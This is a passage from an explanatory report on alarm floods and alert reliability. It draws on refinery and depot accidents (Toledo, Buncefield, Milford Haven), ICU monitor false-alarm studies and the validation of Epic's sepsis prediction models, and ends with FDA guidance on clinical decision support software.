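An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives the usual definition, in which a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes.

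### Benchmarks and measured rates

Three documents contain the main benchmarks. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is known as ISA-18.2. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), known as IEC 62682, is an international standard that incorporates changes from ISA-18.2. EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, publishes the guide *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191.

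| Measure for one operator | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1, at most about 2 | About 1, at most about 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | Fewer than 10 after a major upset; 20 to 100 is hard to cope with |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | – |
| Alarms left on for about a day or longer | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |
| Low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15% and 5% | 80%, 15% and 5% |

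The EEMUA values come from its 2013 edition, which the fourth edition replaced in November 2024. The 2022 revision of IEC 62682 made only minor technical changes. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that the target of one alarm in ten minutes is based on an estimate of how long an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. At the start of an alarm flood, the operator has about one minute per alarm.

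Some of the best plant data come from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes alarm counts for ordinary days and for one exceptional shift at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where an explosion killed two workers in 1998. Maritimafrica's *Alarm overload is undermining safety at sea* reports measurements that the ship certifier Lloyd's Register made on 11 vessels.

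| Place and period | Average alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Toledo refinery, January to March 2022 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| Toledo refinery, restart in July 2022 | 5 |
| Toledo refinery, day of the fire | 42 |
| Longford, ordinary days | 2 to 3 |
| Longford, one 12-hour shift | 118 |
| Some cruise ships, worst days | 18 |

Toledo's average alarm rate met the benchmark in ordinary months. The plants with published counts are often those that had accidents, so the table does not show how common alarm floods are. The ships are a partial exception to this pattern. Fewer than half of them met even a looser benchmark of 30 alarms an hour.

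A monthly average can also hide a flood. As the CSB points out, 1% of a month is about seven hours, so a plant could meet the target even if one operator spent almost a whole shift in a flood. On the day of the Toledo fire, 69% of the ten-minute periods exceeded the flood rate. If the other 29 days of a month had no floods, the monthly figure would be only 2.3%.

The CSB therefore asked ISA to add targets for single floods. ISA intends to do so, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), and has begun work on a third edition of the standard.

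### Milford Haven and Three Mile Island

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators kept one of them running. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was closed, but the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and liquid escaped through relief valves into the flare system, which burns off excess gas. A pipe there broke about five hours after the storm began, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded, injuring 26 people.

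The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated and found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, about one every two seconds. The system gave 87% of its alarms high priority, so the operators could not use priority to decide which to deal with first.

The operators could not see the valve, and the screen showed the wrong position for it. Comparing the flows into and out of the vessel would have revealed that liquid was building up, but no display showed this balance, and the operators had no time to work it out during the flood of alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* now advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

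A misleading valve signal had also contributed to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. The light on the control panel went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, and the operators took this as proof that the valve had closed. The presidential commission that investigated found that more than 100 alarms sounded in the first minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

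They could have checked the temperature in the pipe beyond the valve. It was high, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so they were used to high readings and this one was less convincing.

### The Toledo refinery fire

On the morning of 20 September 2022, problems began at a BP-operated refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and then spread from unit to unit. Operators received 3,712 alarms in about 12 hours, an average of one every 12 seconds.

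| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:41 p.m. | To lower the level in an overfull drum, an operator opens a valve that sends naphtha, a flammable liquid, to a tower. |
| 6:09 | The tower overflows into a second drum, which normally holds fuel gas. |
| 6:10 | The high-level alarm for the gas drum sounds. |
| 6:17 | A second, higher alarm sounds, and an operator radios the workers outside. |
| 6:20 | Naphtha has reached a furnace. |
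| 6:46 | Vapour from naphtha that two workers have released onto the ground catches fire and kills them. |
| 7:04 | The control room closes the naphtha valve. |

Operators received 55 alarms between the first alarm for the gas drum and the radio call seven minutes later. The naphtha took about 11 minutes to pass through the drum to the furnace, so the delay used most of the time available.

The control room's two electronic level gauges for the gas drum gave different readings. The radar gauge showed liquid at the top of its range. The other gauge, which calculated the level from the liquid's pressure as if the liquid were about as dense as water, stayed near 67%. Naphtha is only 0.72 times as dense as water, so this gauge would read about 72% even with liquid at the top of its range, and could never reach its highest alarm limit.

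The disagreement was therefore evidence that the drum contained something lighter than water. But staff who drained the drum believed it held its usual liquid, a solution of water and amine, a chemical for cleaning gas. Workers outside could see the level through a glass tube on the drum but could not tell from it what the liquid was. Both gauges and the tube covered only the bottom six feet of a drum almost 15 feet tall, so nobody could measure how much more liquid was coming in. The same two gauges had disagreed in a similar incident in 2019, which the refinery investigated without recommending any action on them.

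The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was a clue to the source. It signaled high flow from the overflowing unit to the gas drum, and at one point it sounded 22 times in a minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone acted on it. An operator had also shelved (temporarily silenced) two high-level alarms for the tower. Shelving is a normal way to reduce noise, but here it removed a reminder of where the naphtha was.

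The CSB concludes that the alarm flood contributed to the deaths and that deadbands and delays would have made it more manageable. These measures would probably not have ended the flood, however. In those 75 minutes, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times, or 102 times every ten minutes. If each had sounded only once, there would still have been 27 every ten minutes, almost three times the rate that counts as a flood.

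The refinery had counted an alarm followed by an operator's response as a safeguard against this overflow, but it had no written procedure for a high liquid level in the gas drum and no automatic system to stop the flow. These measures could have reduced the need for a quick response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a basic safety alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which allows for failure at least one time in ten. One Toledo operator told the CSB that the situation had seemed to be a "normal upset", so fewer alarms alone might not have led the crew to shut the plant down.

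The refinery now measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly and reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to the CSB.

### Buncefield: when the alarm stays silent

In the early hours of 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. The tank's level gauge, which had alarms, failed, and so did a separate backup switch that should have sounded an alarm and stopped the flow when the tank was too full.

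According to ARIA, the French government's accident database, the gauge reading stopped changing at about 3 a.m. although petrol kept flowing in, the tank began to overflow at 5:20, and the vapour exploded at 6:01. No one died, but 43 people were injured and about 2,000 had to leave the area, according to an IChemE summary.

At Buncefield, the gauge alarms relied on the gauge's reading, so they could not sound once it had stuck below their limits. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) explains that the backup switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and that the supplier had not communicated this. Control-system records show no final high-level alarm, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls*.

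The operators could not tell from an alarm's silence whether it was working or had failed. Operators also tend to look less often at an alert that has long been correctly silent, but the Buncefield staff had reason to be suspicious. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) reports that the gauging system had developed 14 faults in three months. According to IChemE, staff distrusted the gauges and switches so much that they set an alarm clock for the time when a tank should be nearly full.

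Staff used the clock as a check that did not depend on the gauge. They calculated how long a tank would take to fill by dividing its empty space by the filling rate. A tank with room for 2,000 cubic metres takes four hours to fill at 500 cubic metres an hour, but only if the flow stays constant. At 890 cubic metres an hour, the rate into Tank 912 shortly before the explosion, the same tank would fill in a little over two hours. Staff also had some control over only one of the filling lines, and used the clock for that line.

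That night, the operators could have noticed that the level reading for a tank had stopped rising while the tank was still filling. But the gauging system had only one display screen, and nothing drew attention to a reading that stayed normal when it should have risen. The operators also could not tell from the control room that the backup switch was not working.

Only a test can reveal this kind of failure. Suppose a switch has a 10% chance of failing unnoticed in a year. If staff test it once a year, it will be out of action about 5% of the time, because a failure lasts half a year on average before a test finds it. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%. But more tests would not necessarily have helped at Buncefield, because leaving the lever unsecured after a test could disable the switch.

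### Alarms as routine information

For *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) observed experienced operators in nuclear control rooms. Many indicators were outside their usual range even when the plant was running well, for example because equipment was under maintenance. Deciding which changes mattered was therefore harder than noticing that something had changed.

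Operators used their knowledge of the day's work to interpret alarms. During a pump test, they expected certain alarms, and a missing one could be more informative than one that sounded. They also changed alarm limits to create reminders. For example, an operator who needs to stop filling a tank at 60% can set an alarm at that level and attend to other work. Herdt and colleagues describe another nuclear field study in which operators tightened limits or added early alarms for readings they suspected of drifting.

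However, Herdt and colleagues note that letting operators change alarm limits sometimes leads to more missed events and gives the operators extra work. Someone on the next shift may not know why an alarm is set where it is. Operators can also come to treat an alarm that should require action as routine. At Longford, according to Human Reliability, the plant habitually ran beyond its alarm limits.

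The field studies describe what operators do, and do not measure whether it makes plants safer.

### Learned fault detectors and fewer nuisance alarms

An ordinary process alarm checks one reading at a time, while a learned fault detector checks many together. Engineers train the detector on data from normal operation, so that it learns how the readings usually vary with each other. It then scores new readings by how far they depart from that pattern. A common method, principal component analysis, summarises many related readings in a few combinations.

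Such a detector could find a fault like the one at Buncefield. If petrol flows at 500 cubic metres an hour into a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres, the level should rise by one metre an hour. A constant level reading, though normal at other times, would then indicate a fault. A simple calculation could detect this mismatch without any learning, if the system had reliable flow data.

When faults are rare, a learned detector, like any binary alert, can produce mostly false alarms. If it checks the plant every minute and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of checks, it will produce about 43 false alarms a month. If there is one real fault a month and the detector finds it, about one alarm in 44 will be true. Adding these alarms to a busy control room could make alarm floods worse.

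Analyses of stored data suggest that plants could operate with far fewer alarms. Herdt and colleagues cite work in which two main alarms would have been enough to represent a three-day alarm flood. But researchers chose those two after the event, and the next flood may have another cause. In a student project, Snelgar examined six months of alarms at an industrial site and identified changes that could reduce the alarm rate by 40%. This is more directly useful to the site, though the 40% is still an estimate.

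*Managing the unexpected* (2025) looks for measures of control-system use that could predict whether an operator will respond correctly to an alarm, so that the system can offer timely advice. According to the paper, plants often do not record suitable data.

Herdt and colleagues tested a related idea in the laboratory. They tracked the eyes of 24 engineering students who tried to predict alarms in recordings of a simulated plant and kept a tank level within limits. If a student had looked at a reading at least twice shortly before its alarm, and the reading met a further condition such as being close to its limit, the system muted the alarm's sound and made its visual signal less prominent. Students preferred this to ordinary alarms, but it did not significantly improve their control of the tank. An operator can also look at a reading without understanding it, so the method could mute an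 alarm that the operator still needs.

Language models can choose a response as well as detect faults. Vyas and Mercangöz connected four small models to their simulated plant, which has 22 alarms, and tested them on 20 scenarios with one or more faults. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With three of the models, it stopped in between five and eight when each proposed action was checked before the system carried it out.

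The type of check mattered most for the weakest model. With that model, the plant stopped 13 times with no check, 7 times with fixed rules about permitted actions, and 15 times when a language model judged the actions. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, none of the single actions the researchers evaluated could have kept the plant running, so better diagnosis alone would not have helped.

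These results come from a simulation without human operators. One of the checks predicted the effect of each action using the same model that simulated the plant, so its predictions were more accurate than they would be for a real plant. Neither this work nor the eye-tracking experiment tested a system with professional operators in a working plant. The changes at the Toledo refinery are in a working plant, but they concern how it measures and reviews alarm floods and do not include a learned detector.

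## Medicine: device alarms and patient-risk predictions

A nurse who hears an alarm can usually walk to the bed and look at the patient, whereas a refinery operator cannot see inside a drum. Checking takes time away from other patients, and it works best for alarms about what is happening now. Many hospitals also use software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill in the next few hours. If a patient still seems well, a nurse cannot tell by looking whether the prediction is right.

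### How a heart monitor produces an alarm

Electrodes on the patient's chest pick up the heart's electrical activity. Each contraction of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, produces a spike in the signal. The monitor's program finds the spikes, measures the gaps between them and examines their shape, since an unusually wide spike suggests that the beat began in the wrong place. It then applies fixed rules to these measurements to decide when to give an alarm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) lists the rules for one widely used monitor. That monitor gives an alarm for asystole, meaning the heart has stopped, if it finds no spike for about five or six seconds. It gives one for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and possibly fatal rhythm, after six or more abnormal beats in a row at 100 a minute or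 faster.

A patient's movements can set off a false heart-rhythm alarm. When a patient brushes their teeth, for example, the arm movement disturbs an electrode and produces fast, regular waves that look like ventricular tachycardia. An electrode that has dried out or come loose can also set off a false alarm by making the signal drop out.

The monitor combines signals from five electrodes into seven leads, or views of the same heartbeat. In one of Drew and colleagues' examples, six leads seemed to show a dangerous rhythm and the seventh showed a normal one. The bedside screen displayed only two of the six. A nurse who checked the alarm against the screen would have seen it apparently confirmed, but the patient's pulse would have been better evidence.

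The program can also miss real heartbeats when the spikes are small. Under a US standard, monitors should ignore waves below 0.15 millivolts, but some manufacturers set the limit higher, for example at 0.5 millivolts. In 91% of the false asystole alarms that Drew and colleagues examined, a heartbeat was clearly visible in at least one lead.

### Alarms in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day per occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

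Four nurse scientists then judged all 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types, using the seven leads and other signals such as blood pressure.

| Alarm | Number | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |
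| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow beats) | 1,260 | 97% |
| All six | 12,671 | 89% |

Overall, about 11% of the alarms were therefore true, but the figure was 68% for ventricular fibrillation alarms. A nurse who assumed that every alarm was equally unlikely to be true would badly underestimate the risk of ventricular fibrillation, one of the most dangerous arrhythmias, when its alarm sounded.

A single patient with weak spikes produced 45% of the 12,671 alarms, but this does not explain the high rate of false alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

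Many true alarms also required no treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, the monitors gave 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 12 of these were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and one of the six patients who had them survived to leave hospital.

Poor signals were a smaller problem than the researchers expected, affecting 9% of the false alarms. Unsuitable settings caused many of the nuisance alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, but the alarm limit stayed at the hospital's default of 130. The monitor produced 211 alarms an hour over six days, and most of them were for a condition the staff already knew about.

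The researchers judged alarms and did not search the silent periods for dangerous rhythms, so the study gives no miss rate.

### Where "80% to 99% false" comes from

Papers often repeat that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) gives this range for "false or clinically insignificant" alarms and cites one source for it. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives 85% to 99% for alarms described the same way. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 86% to 99.5% and describes all of these alarms as false. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, gave 85% to 99% in a 2013 warning as the share of alarms that needed no clinical intervention.

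The original studies measured different things in different patients. Fernandes and colleagues describe a week of observations by Lawless in a children's intensive care unit, where staff recorded 2,176 alarms. The staff judged 68% false and attributed 26% to their own handling of the patient or equipment. Only 5% led to a change in treatment. A writer could therefore cite the same data as "68% false" or "94% unimportant". Tsien and Fackler (1997) found that 86% of alarms were false in another children's unit. Atzema and colleagues (2006) found that 99.4% were false among low-risk emergency patients with chest pain, in whom true alarms were bound to be rare.

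Across studies published up to 2015, the share of monitor alarms that called for action ranged from under 1% to 36%. That range is a poor guide to any particular ward. Most alarms in every study needed no action, but a nurse would have good reason to treat an alarm with a one-in-three chance of needing action differently from one with a chance of one in 200.

Recent alarm counts are still very high. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit from pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Of these alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The researchers infer that many were unwarranted, but duration is only indirect evidence of this because a short fall in a baby's oxygen can be real.

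### Alarm fatigue and response times

Alarm fatigue means staff who hear too many alarms become desensitised and respond late or not at all. It overlaps with the cry-wolf effect, but it may depend on the number of alarms as well as the share that are false. Drew and colleagues describe a death at a US hospital in 2010. The patient's monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

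Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, looked for this effect with video cameras in a children's hospital. They classified alarms by whether they called for action, rather than as true or false, because studies use those words differently. About 87% of alarms about the patient's condition in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, called for no action. Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had produced more of these non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. They describe the study as exploratory, with too few cases to adjust for several factors at once. A busy period could have produced both more alarms and slower responses.

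*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) drew on 551 hours of recorded care. According to Becker's Hospital Review, only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. The response times are for alarms that sounded while the nurse was outside the room, and they varied widely with the circumstances.

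| Circumstance | Median response if so | Median response if not |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm indicated a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min |
| The nurse had only this patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min |
| The patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| No family member was in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min |

These differences look more like deliberate choices than numbness to alarms. Nurses came sooner when the danger was greater, when past alarms had been useful or when nobody else was watching the child. There were 234 needless alarms for each useful one, so dropping other work every time is worthwhile only if a late response to a real problem is more than 234 times as bad as a needless interruption. But response times rose by about 15% with each hour of a shift, which looks like fatigue.

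Fernandes and colleagues cite a finding that nurses match their response rate to the share of alarms they believe are true, so if they think 10% of a monitor's alarms are true, they answer about 10% of them. This resembles the probability matching seen in laboratory experiments, but the nurses may be answering the most serious alarms rather than a random 10%.

In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), intensive care nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off 61% of alarms without finding the cause. This fell to 53% after they received a manual on managing alarms. The survey *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) found no significant difference in reported alarm fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, but only 70 nurses took part.

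### The alarm standard

IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarm systems in medical electrical equipment. It bases an alarm's priority on what could happen if nobody responds and how soon.

| Possible result of no response | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

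"Immediate" means harm could develop before anyone has time to correct the problem by hand, and "prompt" means there is usually enough time. The standard also specifies how alarms look and sound. For example, a high-priority alarm has a flashing red light and a burst of ten tones, and a medium-priority alarm has a flashing yellow light and three tones.

As in process plants, the priority does not depend on how likely the alarm is to be true. The standard leaves other rules and manufacturers to determine which events set off an alarm, so a compliant monitor can still give mostly false alarms. Staff also may not recognise the common sounds. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care nurses could identify only 9 to 14 of the 23 alarms in their unit. A 2020 amendment introduced sounds that resemble what they stand for, such as a heartbeat for a heart alarm.

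### Alarms that do not sound

If movement disturbs the heart signal for long enough, the monitors in San Francisco stop checking for dangerous rhythms. They give a technical alarm when this happens, so staff can find out that a dangerous rhythm would go undetected. Recent failures of diabetes devices gave users less warning.

A continuous glucose monitor uses a sensor under the skin to measure blood sugar every few minutes, and sounds an alert if the level becomes dangerously low or high. The operator is usually the patient, who may be asleep and so depends on the sound. In 2025, Dexcom recalled receivers for several of its monitors because the speaker could lose contact with the circuit board, a failure that, as at Buncefield, only a test could reveal. The screen could still display a dangerous reading, but a sleeping user might not hear an alert.

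Many users get these alerts on a phone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in February 2025 that people had missed alerts because of their phone settings, for example after a software update or when they connected headphones.

The sensor can also be at fault. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods. It had received reports of 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected to the fault. A falsely low reading can prevent an alert for high blood sugar and lead the user to skip insulin. A finger-prick test would reveal the error, but a user has little reason to do one while the readings seem plausible.

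Shutting a device down when its alarm fails is not always safe. In August 2025, Tandem reported that a speaker fault in some of its insulin pumps could trigger an error that stops insulin delivery.

### Predicting sepsis: the first Epic model

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths. Early signs such as fever and a fast pulse are common in patients who never develop sepsis, so hospitals have begun using software to help identify it.

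The most widely used programs come from Epic, a US company that sells electronic health record systems. Every 15 minutes, the software turns data such as age, pulse and laboratory results into a score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it produces an alert. The first version, released in 2018, was a regression model, which adds up weighted inputs.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

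| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and its positive predictive value was 12%. The absence of an alert lowered a patient's chance of sepsis only slightly, from 6.6% to 5.4%. These figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.5, well below the 1.3 of the deliberately imperfect alert in Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments.

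The alerts also added little to what clinicians already knew. They identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified 63% of patients correctly, which is a different quantity. A program that never gave an alert would have classified 93% of these patients correctly.

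Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes part of the difference to how sepsis was defined. Epic had defined it by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to show when the illness began.

### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original, four years after the Michigan results. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays in four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that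 the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time before sepsis | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |

The new model was better than the old one at every site. At the same hit rate, between 7% and 14% of the old model's alerts were correct. But most of the new model's alerts were still false, and a threshold that suited one hospital would have been quite wrong for another.

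The 60% hit rate leaves out some patients the model could not help. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the hit rate there to about 42%.

The PPV also depends on what counts as one case. In the table, each hospital visit is one case, although the median Michigan patient received 93 scores. When Wong and colleagues counted each score above the threshold separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, they found a PPV of only 2% to 4%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) likewise reports a lower PPV per prediction (4%) than per patient (14.5%). The per-patient figure suits a hospital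 that adds each patient to a watch list once, while the per-prediction figure is more relevant to a nurse who gets an alert every time a score crosses the threshold.

Checking whether a sepsis alert was true is harder than opening a flagged cargo item. The definition used in the four-site study counts an infection as suspected only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore make it more likely that the alert counts as a hit. But if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, it may count as false even though it was useful. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, but its effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed the same after hospitals introduced the new model.

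Dutta and colleagues avoided these problems by hiding the scores from clinicians. They studied 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a false alarm rate of 19% and a PPV of 11%. Under the stricter definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 1.2% of patients had sepsis instead of 2.9%, and the PPV fell to about 7%.

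The area under the curve was high, at 0.89, but two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and most of those patients were easy to rule out. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the area was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, which they often do when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from flagging patients whose doctors were already worried about them.

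A nurse who receives a patient-risk alert can take the patient's temperature and look for signs of infection. If the temperature is normal and there are no signs of infection, the alert may be false, or it may have come before any signs appeared. A list of the model's inputs is little help in telling which, because it does not show how the model combined dozens of readings into a score.

### Overrides and patient outcomes

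Clinicians reject many alerts about risk. In their review of drug-safety alerts, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96%. Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a sepsis system called TREWS, in which clinicians record whether they agree with an alert. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and rejected most of those, confirming sepsis in 38%. The system had flagged 82% of sepsis cases. A high override rate may simply reflect a low positive predictive value (PPV), and it does not show how many of the rejected alerts were true.

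A model's accuracy is not enough to show whether its alerts help patients. Staff who respond well may treat patients earlier even when the model is poor, and a good model may make no difference if staff already know which patients are at risk. But *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured the effects of using them.

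The best-known result comes from TREWS, which monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* presents this as rare evidence that an AI alert can improve outcomes. But every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the result is better evidence for responding quickly than for having the alert. The comparison was also not randomised. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients with clearer symptoms or on better-staffed wards, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

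Randomised trials are smaller. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews a US trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which an alert also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so their separate effects are unknown. In a Thai trial, alerts raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median time fell by only four minutes.

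Other results are mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes one trial with fewer deaths and another with no material effect on sepsis outcomes. It also covers Gallo and colleagues' study of general deterioration alerts, which compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold. These patients are nearly alike apart from the alert, and those above the threshold were less likely to need more intensive care.

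In the largest trial, Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced a simple sepsis alert, which used no machine learning, in stages to wards in five Saudi hospitals, with 60,055 patients. The alert sounded when at least two of breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state were abnormal. The risk of death in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alert. This is the strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, but it does not show that Epic's models can. Wong and colleagues did not measure deaths prevented and call for research on this.

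### The US test: can a clinician review the basis?

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets four criteria. The agency explains how it applies them in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. To be exempt, the software must:

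1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace
2. work with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as diagnoses and single test results
3. support a professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement
4. enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

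For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the data the software uses and explain in plain language how developers built and tested it. The agency also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. These details would help with two of the obstacles to checking an alert, a lack of data and a lack of knowledge about the classifier.

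Explanations do not help someone who has no time to read them. The FDA therefore considers that software for urgent, critical decisions fails the fourth criterion, however well its recommendations are explained. It gives automation bias as a reason, and expects people to follow software more readily when they cannot consider other information. The examples in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's document, show which software meets the criterion and which does not.

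| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Warns of a known interaction between two drugs | Not a device, if it meets the fourth criterion |
| Predicts the future risk of heart disease from routine data | No intention to enforce device rules |
| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Detects sepsis from patient records and gives an alarm | Device |
| Detects deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and gives an alert | Device |

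An alert that fails the test is still allowed, but it falls under the FDA's rules for devices, which for many products include a review before sale. In April 2024, for instance, the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The guidance is not legally binding, and it leaves some cases open because, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Epic's newer model, for example, gave a median of 1.9 hours' warning at Emory and 10.3 in Oregon. Ten hours is long enough to repeat tests and ask a colleague, but two may not be.

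The test covers what the software is intended to make possible, not whether a busy clinician will read the explanation. A clinician who does read it may still learn little about the alert's accuracy on their own ward, because the published results may come from somewhere else. At the same hit rate, the PPV of Epic's newer model was twice as high in Oregon as in Michigan.

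## Who is responsible when a person acted on an alert alone

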